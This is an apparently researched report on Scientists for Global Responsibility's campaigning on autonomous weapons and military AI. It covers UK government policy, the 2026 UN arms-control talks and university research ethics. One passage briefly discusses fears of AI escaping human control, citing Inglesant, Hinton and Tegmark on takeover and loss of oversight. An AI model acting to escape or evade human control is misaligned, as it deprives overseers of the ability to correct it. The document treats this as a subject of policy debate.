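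Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on armed drones, expected autonomous weapons to develop in a "modular way", from new combinations of existing parts. Better navigation or landing is harmless enough by itself, but Burt was concerned about the "critical functions" connected with the use of force. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought a competent group could make a small autonomous armed drone and field it in large numbers within 18 months to two years. Burt also worried about hacking, misuse, and accidents in systems too complex to understand fully. He left the legal questions to the physicist John Finney's article in the same issue.

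Events have broadly followed the direction Sharkey and Burt described. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones in 2020 that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. They did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating this way. By April 2026, *Polluter and cyber elites* (Simms, 2026) was describing autonomous weapons as a rapidly established feature of conflict, though it did not name a specific weapon.

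It is harder to say how far the human role has shrunk. Many drones use software only to steer towards a target that an operator has already picked, so they do not count as autonomous weapons. The blog post *Autonomous AI warfare* cites a 2026 press report headlined "UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval". This suggests that at least one government is considering the step that Sharkey predicted, but not that it has fielded such a weapon. Russell estimated what a group could build, so the absence of mass attacks by improvised autonomous drones would not prove him wrong.

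### The case against a ban

Some roboticists, notably Ronald Arkin in the United States, argue that autonomous weapons could save civilian lives because a machine does not panic, take revenge or shoot early to protect itself. If such weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same situations, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

Sharkey and Burt both reply that people have made similar promises about armed drones. Sharkey wrote that an "illusion of accuracy" had encouraged drone attacks across a wider area, and that many civilians were dying as a result. This is a good point, because a weapon that halves civilian deaths per strike will still kill more civilians if an army strikes three times as often. Neither gives figures to show that this has happened.

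In the 2018 report, Simms and Parkinson cite research in which 98% of the matches made by the London police's facial recognition system were false. The technology has improved since then, but looking for a few people in a crowd is difficult even for a good system. If a drone searched for ten fighters among 10,000 people, using software that classified 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians correctly, it would find about ten fighters and wrongly identify about 100 civilians as fighters.

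Soldiers make mistakes in crowds too, and no SGR author compares their error rate with a machine's. Sharkey answers that people can be held accountable. A government could make the commander who launches an autonomous weapon legally responsible for whatever it does. Sharkey includes commanders among those who might be to blame but does not discuss such a rule.

Another objection is that a ban would restrain only the countries that obey it. Simms and Parkinson point to the treaties on chemical weapons and blinding lasers as evidence that states can give up a weapon. But inspectors can look for stocks of a chemical, whereas a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. Compliance would be even harder to check for the weapons Burt describes, which are assembled from existing parts, many of them with civilian uses. None of SGR's authors explains how anyone would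 check it. A ban could still discourage companies from selling the weapons openly and make using them more politically damaging, even if some states cheated.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is also unsettled. Burt criticised the British government for reserving the term for machines that understand "higher-level intent", which excludes most weapons that could be built soon. A definition based on the functions that select and attack targets is more practical, but it raises the question of whether to include existing defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Simms and Parkinson do not define the weapons they want to ban. At one point they give armed drones as an example of autonomous weaponry, although most armed drones in 2018 had a human pilot.

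### Civilian AI and corporate power

Autonomous weapons are only one of SGR's concerns about AI, and often not the main one. In *An AI apocalypse isn't the problem*, published in *New Scientist*, Simms (2018) wrote that the debate focused too much on technological utopia and the end of humanity. He thought AI could instead entrench the existing order and worsen inequality and overconsumption. The SGR report, published the same month, also concluded that AI would probably give more power to those who already had it.

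The report gives reasons to expect more inequality, but it does not show that a catastrophe is less likely, and its account of nuclear weapons describes one way a catastrophe could happen. The ranking therefore applies mainly to the fear of machines that escape human control, and SGR's writers do not entirely agree about that either. Inglesant (2025), in *Responsible AI*, contrasts "Skynet-style" stories of a machine takeover with what he sees as the present danger, that AI will make so many decisions that people can no longer oversee them. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, on the risk of losing control, and Tegmark's warning that a race to build AI more capable than people would be a "suicide race".

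Most of Inglesant's article is about civilian AI. He argues that governments and companies are abandoning responsible development in their hurry to compete. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, for example, over 60 nations endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not.

One section covers military work by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In early 2024 OpenAI relaxed its restrictions on weapons and military uses, which shows how easily a company can change a voluntary rule. That December it joined the arms company Anduril to develop defences against drones. These defences target machines, so the partnership is not evidence that OpenAI was helping to build weapons that choose human targets.

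In 2018 pressure from employees led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, and Burt took this as proof that scientists and engineers could influence military technology. This hopeful part of Burt's argument weakened in February 2025, when Google dropped its own pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That October, Parkinson (2025), in *Polluter and cyber elites*, told SGR's annual conference that technology companies had discarded earlier commitments to limit military work. The employees did succeed, but no law or binding contract secured the result, so it lasted only as long as the company's policy.

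In *The AI surge*, Inglesant (2026) returns to the civilian industry and reports that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon planned to spend $660 billion that year, mostly on AI. He calls military use of AI an especially important ethical issue but leaves it for a separate article. At the start of December 2026, SGR's *Emerging technologies* page listed no such article.

The page's latest article on AI, by James Parr, is about the obstacles to making AI a force for good. SGR put it online in September 2026. Parr runs an AI company and had spoken on the same theme at the 2025 conference. The summary in SGR's *Responsible Science Conference 2025* programme does not mention weapons. It says that he supports "AI for good" but wants to know when such projects do harm.

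Simms's 2026 article again deals mostly with corporate power, including targeted advertising, data centres and media ownership. It briefly repeats Parkinson's points about military AI and the slow progress of arms control. Simms thinks the most necessary reform is to protect and expand media free of private owners and advertising, and he makes no separate proposal on autonomous weapons.

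## Campaigning for a ban and the UK government's response

SGR's visible role in the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is modest. It has had a liaison, Nico Edwards, and it publishes the coalition's arguments in its journal. Manthorpe Rizatepe ended her 2021 article there with suggestions for readers, such as asking their university department to sign a pledge against autonomous weapons or writing to the campaign's coordinator.

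Other organisations do more of the lobbying than SGR. UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the work of the United Nations, provides the campaign's coordinator and works closely with MPs and peers. Article 36, which specialises in the law on weapons, follows the UN talks and comments on draft wording. Drone Wars UK gives evidence to Parliament. In December 2021, all three signed the campaign's letter to the defence secretary on behalf of its steering committee, as did Amnesty International UK and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. SGR did not sign the letter, which sets out what the coalition wants.

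Campaign Against Arms Trade has more in common with SGR's research on military funding. SGR lists a talk that Stuart Parkinson gave to its online conference in September 2021 on the growing military involvement in universities.

### What the treaty would ban

*The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021) requests a legally binding treaty in two parts. The first would prohibit weapons that can target people autonomously. The second would keep all other weapons under meaningful human control through further prohibitions and positive duties on the armed forces that use them.

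Under such a treaty, a drone that searched a street for people who looked like fighters would be illegal. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles could remain legal if its crew limited where it operated, for how long and against what. The crew would also have to understand what pattern of sensor data makes the gun fire (its "target profile") and what else might match that pattern. SGR's 2018 report had left open whether a ban would cover such defences.

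According to Manthorpe Rizatepe, the coalition had called since 2012 for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using lethal autonomous weapons. By 2021 it was asking instead for a complete ban on some weapons and rules for the rest. It still seeks binding law, but "pre-emptive" is less accurate now that armed forces have begun to use such weapons. SGR's own demand in 2018, for a ban on development and deployment, is closer to the coalition's original one.

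The draft that states have been discussing at the UN is weaker than either version. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes the draft's central requirement as "appropriate human judgement and control". The draft omits the campaign's main prohibition, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and Article 36 thought states were unlikely to add one soon.

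### The government's case against new law

In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would be a "global leader" in setting standards for new military technology. But at the CCW that year, British representatives repeatedly said that a new legal framework was neither necessary nor desirable. They argued that international humanitarian law, the law on how armed forces may fight, already covered autonomous weapons.

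The UK campaign wrote to the defence secretary in late 2020 asking for a change of policy. The MoD replied that some of the technology could help armed forces obey the law and protect civilians, and that a binding instrument which hampered its "legitimate development and use" would be "counterproductive". UNA-UK answered that a ban need not stop technology that protects civilians, and asked the government to publish any research it had on the effects of a treaty. Manthorpe Rizatepe gave the example of robots that dispose of explosives, which a well-drafted treaty would allow.

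These replies work well against the claim that any treaty would hold back useful technology, but less well against a government that expects autonomous weapons to attack people more accurately than soldiers do, because weapons that attack people are the ones the campaign most wants to prohibit.

In November 2021 ministers changed how they described British policy. They had previously said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but now they promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. Campaigners saw this as a weaker commitment and asked whether a person would always take part in the decision to attack. In the House of Lords, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, proposed an amendment that would legally require the government to review the effects of AI weapons on the armed forces and Britain's part in the international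 talks. He withdrew it, but the minister agreed to discuss the subject with parliamentarians and campaigners.

The government explained its position more fully in the 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy and an accompanying policy paper. It said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement would be unacceptable. It also dropped its old definition of autonomy as an understanding of "higher level command intent", which Peter Burt had criticised in SGR's journal three years earlier. UK Stop Killer Robots' *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* welcomed both changes and suggested that pressure from parliamentarians and campaigners had helped bring about the fuller explanation.

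The new phrase is hard to apply because the government did not explain how to judge what a context requires. One officer might approve each target a drone finds. Another might tell the drone to patrol ten square kilometres for an hour and attack any armoured vehicle it detects. Both officers are involved, but only the first decides on each attack. The campaign criticised the policy for setting no limits on time or area, and for leaving unclear whether a machine could fire on people without a human decision.

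Peers sought clearer answers through nine written questions in August and September 2022, and UNA-UK published the campaign's analysis of the replies. The Bishop of Oxford asked for an assurance that a person would supervise every decision to take a life. The government did not give one, but said people could exercise control by setting a system's "operational parameters" in advance, so the second officer's drone might be acceptable. The campaign agrees that such limits can be part of meaningful control, but it disagrees with the government partly over how tight they must be.

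The government also objected that, because states did not agree on definitions, a treaty would have to "ban undefined systems", which could harm legitimate research. The campaign reasonably replied that agreeing definitions is part of negotiating a treaty. It also accused the government of inconsistency, since ministers wanted new legislation on autonomous ships to help innovation. This comparison is less persuasive, because the legislation would make autonomous ships easier to operate, while the treaty would forbid some weapons.

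### The Lords inquiry and the defence review

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, which heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Drone Wars UK submitted evidence, according to its *Proceed with caution* (2023). Noel Sharkey, whose arguments against autonomous weapons SGR had published, appeared before the committee. SGR's list of its main work on military influence includes no submission to this inquiry or any other government or parliamentary consultation. But the list consists of reports, talks and articles, so SGR may have sent evidence that it did not include.

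In its report of 1 December 2023, the committee found that the MoD's promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" with AI had "not lived up to reality", and that the ministry had not been as open to challenge as it claimed. The committee wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution*.

The committee also asked the government to adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. The government had argued in its evidence that a narrow definition could soon become outdated and make international talks harder. In UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, the committee replied that other states had written flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology. This weakened the government's objection to a treaty, because Britain had cited the lack of agreed definitions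 while declining to offer one.

The government welcomed the report in February 2024 but insisted that it was already acting responsibly. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reported critics' view that ministers had merely confirmed the course they had already chosen. British diplomats had defended that course in the UK Government's *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures*, a 2023 statement to the CCW, which said that a binding instrument could not take the place of sharing good practice on how to apply existing law. Few campaigners would disagree, but a state can share good practice and also sign a treaty.

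Labour came to power in July 2024, and that September Keir Starmer told the UN General Assembly that armed forces were using AI "without agreed rules". Several close allies, including Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, already wanted binding rules, as Article 36 pointed out in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*. When parliamentarians asked in October whether Britain would support a treaty, an MoD minister said only that the government was working "constructively and proactively" in the CCW.

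The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 accepted that autonomous weapons would have a place in British strategy and warned that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". The Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours objected that the review did not explain how Britain would uphold such standards itself. He chaired a meeting on the subject at Westminster, co-hosted by the Stop Killer Robots campaign. UNA-UK reported that all the speakers thought an operator with only seconds to approve a target did not have meaningful control. This would rule out some weapons that keep a person "in the loop", so the dispute is about the quality of human decisions as well as whether a human makes them.

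The House of Commons discussed autonomous weapons on 30 June 2025. Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, has called compliance with humanitarian law "absolutely essential" and promised to keep discussing the weapons with other countries. His position neither rules out a treaty nor commits Britain to one.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Since 2023, a group of government experts at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had been drafting the "elements" of a possible agreement. Its mandate left open whether the result would be legally binding. The mandate expired in 2026, so states had to decide at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November what to do next.

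Support for negotiations grew in the year before the conference. The published totals differ because they count different things.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Starting negotiations in the CCW from the draft |
| September 2026 | 76 | Starting negotiations from the draft |
| September 2026 | 130 | A binding agreement in general, at any time since monitoring began |
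| October 2026 | 50 | A strict negotiating mandate at the review conference |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding agreement, counted halfway through the conference |

The September 2026 figures come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), and the November figure from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Both organisations want a treaty. Seventy of the 76 states belonged to the CCW and made up a majority of its members.

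Britain did not join the 42 states in 2025, although France, Germany and 12 other NATO members did. It also did not join the 50 states, led by Ireland, that called in October 2026 for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Britain had earlier argued that existing law is sufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. That was essentially its position in 2019.

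British campaigners had little time to change the government's position. In the petition *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, published on 16 October, Bailey asked the government to support a treaty. The petition had 212 signatures at an early count, and petitions need 10,000 to get a government response.

The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without agreement to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed. A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but supporters made one concession after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. the text still contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms,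 and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the Associated Press gave a similar account of the result. Its report for ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), says states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

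The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Britain did not block this one, but accepting it required no change in British policy. Britain has consistently preferred the CCW to other forums. In May 2025 it helped lead a joint statement describing the CCW as the best opportunity for progress, which Article 36 interpreted as an attempt to stop separate talks in New York. Britain's preference is defensible because Russia and the United States belong to the CCW, and a treaty without them would not bind two of the main developers of these weapons. However, either country can veto a treaty there.

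Løvold argues that states which want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. UNA-UK had raised this possibility with the government years earlier, citing the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW. Britain initially opposed leaving the CCW each time, then joined the talks and signed. Its present reluctance therefore does not reliably predict what it would do if other states finished a treaty. Russia and the United States never joined either treaty, and campaigners would probably have to accept their absence again.

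### The campaign in universities

A university can restrict its own research without waiting for a treaty. In September 2020 the UK campaign began a separate programme for universities, with Amnesty International and Pugwash student groups at 13 institutions that had links to the MoD and arms companies. Pugwash is an international movement of scientists against weapons of mass destruction. In January 2021 the campaign invited student groups at all other British universities to join. SGR publicised this work, but the students and the coalition ran it.

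After the 2022 audit of research projects, the campaign wrote to the heads of the 13 institutions it had studied. As Edwards explains, it asked them to consider several fairly modest steps:

- publish more about the aims and funding of research;
- create proper ethics rules for dual-use projects, and train staff to apply them;
- sign the Future of Life pledge, a public promise not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons.

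Manthorpe Rizatepe had already suggested a contract term to stop funders using research in autonomous weapons. She also described a more ambitious model, the "civil clauses" that 20 German universities have adopted since 1986, in which they promise to do only civilian research. Some Japanese universities have similar policies.

The two approaches would cover different projects. Under a civil clause, a university would refuse an MoD contract for vehicle suspension, even if the work had nothing to do with autonomy. It could still accept a civilian project on coordinating rescue drones, whose results an arms company might later adapt. A contract term could forbid that later use, but it would bind only the organisations that signed, so anyone else could still copy the software if the researchers published it.

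The campaign got few replies from the 13 institutions. Students also tried union motions, open letters, petitions and articles in university newspapers, but Edwards says universities either ignored them or referred them to existing ethics rules. This is the campaigners' account, written about eight months after the letter, and it does not give the number of replies. The account is consistent with the audit's finding that none of the 13 had an ethics policy that mentioned military research.

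Some researchers told the campaign that they had to choose between their ethical views and continuing a project. Better rules would help them most, because they now have to judge the risk themselves and may lose work if they object. The campaign has also asked the government to promise that publicly funded research will never be used in lethal autonomous weapons. When Lord Clement-Jones asked in 2022 how ministers would protect researchers from misuse of their work, he received only a general answer about the defence AI strategy.

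### Two appeals by scientists

SGR has also promoted appeals by scientists about military research budgets. Its list of work on military influence includes an October 2010 letter from 36 British professors to David Cameron, then prime minister. The government was preparing large spending cuts, and the signatories wanted it to cut military research more than civilian science. The *Guardian* and the BBC both covered the appeal on 13 October.

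A week later the government froze the main science budget in cash terms, a milder outcome than many scientists had feared. The professors may have helped, but many other scientists and learned societies were also lobbying ministers. Military research did shrink, though the fall had already begun. Spending on the MoD equipment programmes that SGR later traced fell in both 2009-10 and 2010-11, and the letter appeared halfway through the second of those financial years.

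In April 2019 SGR issued a media release on the opposition of 1,000 researchers and scientists to the European Defence Fund, a European Union plan to pay for military research and development. The EU went ahead with the fund, which began in 2021 with a budget of about €8 billion over seven years. The researchers' appeal could have influenced the rules on what the fund may support, but showing this would require evidence from the officials and politicians who wrote those rules.
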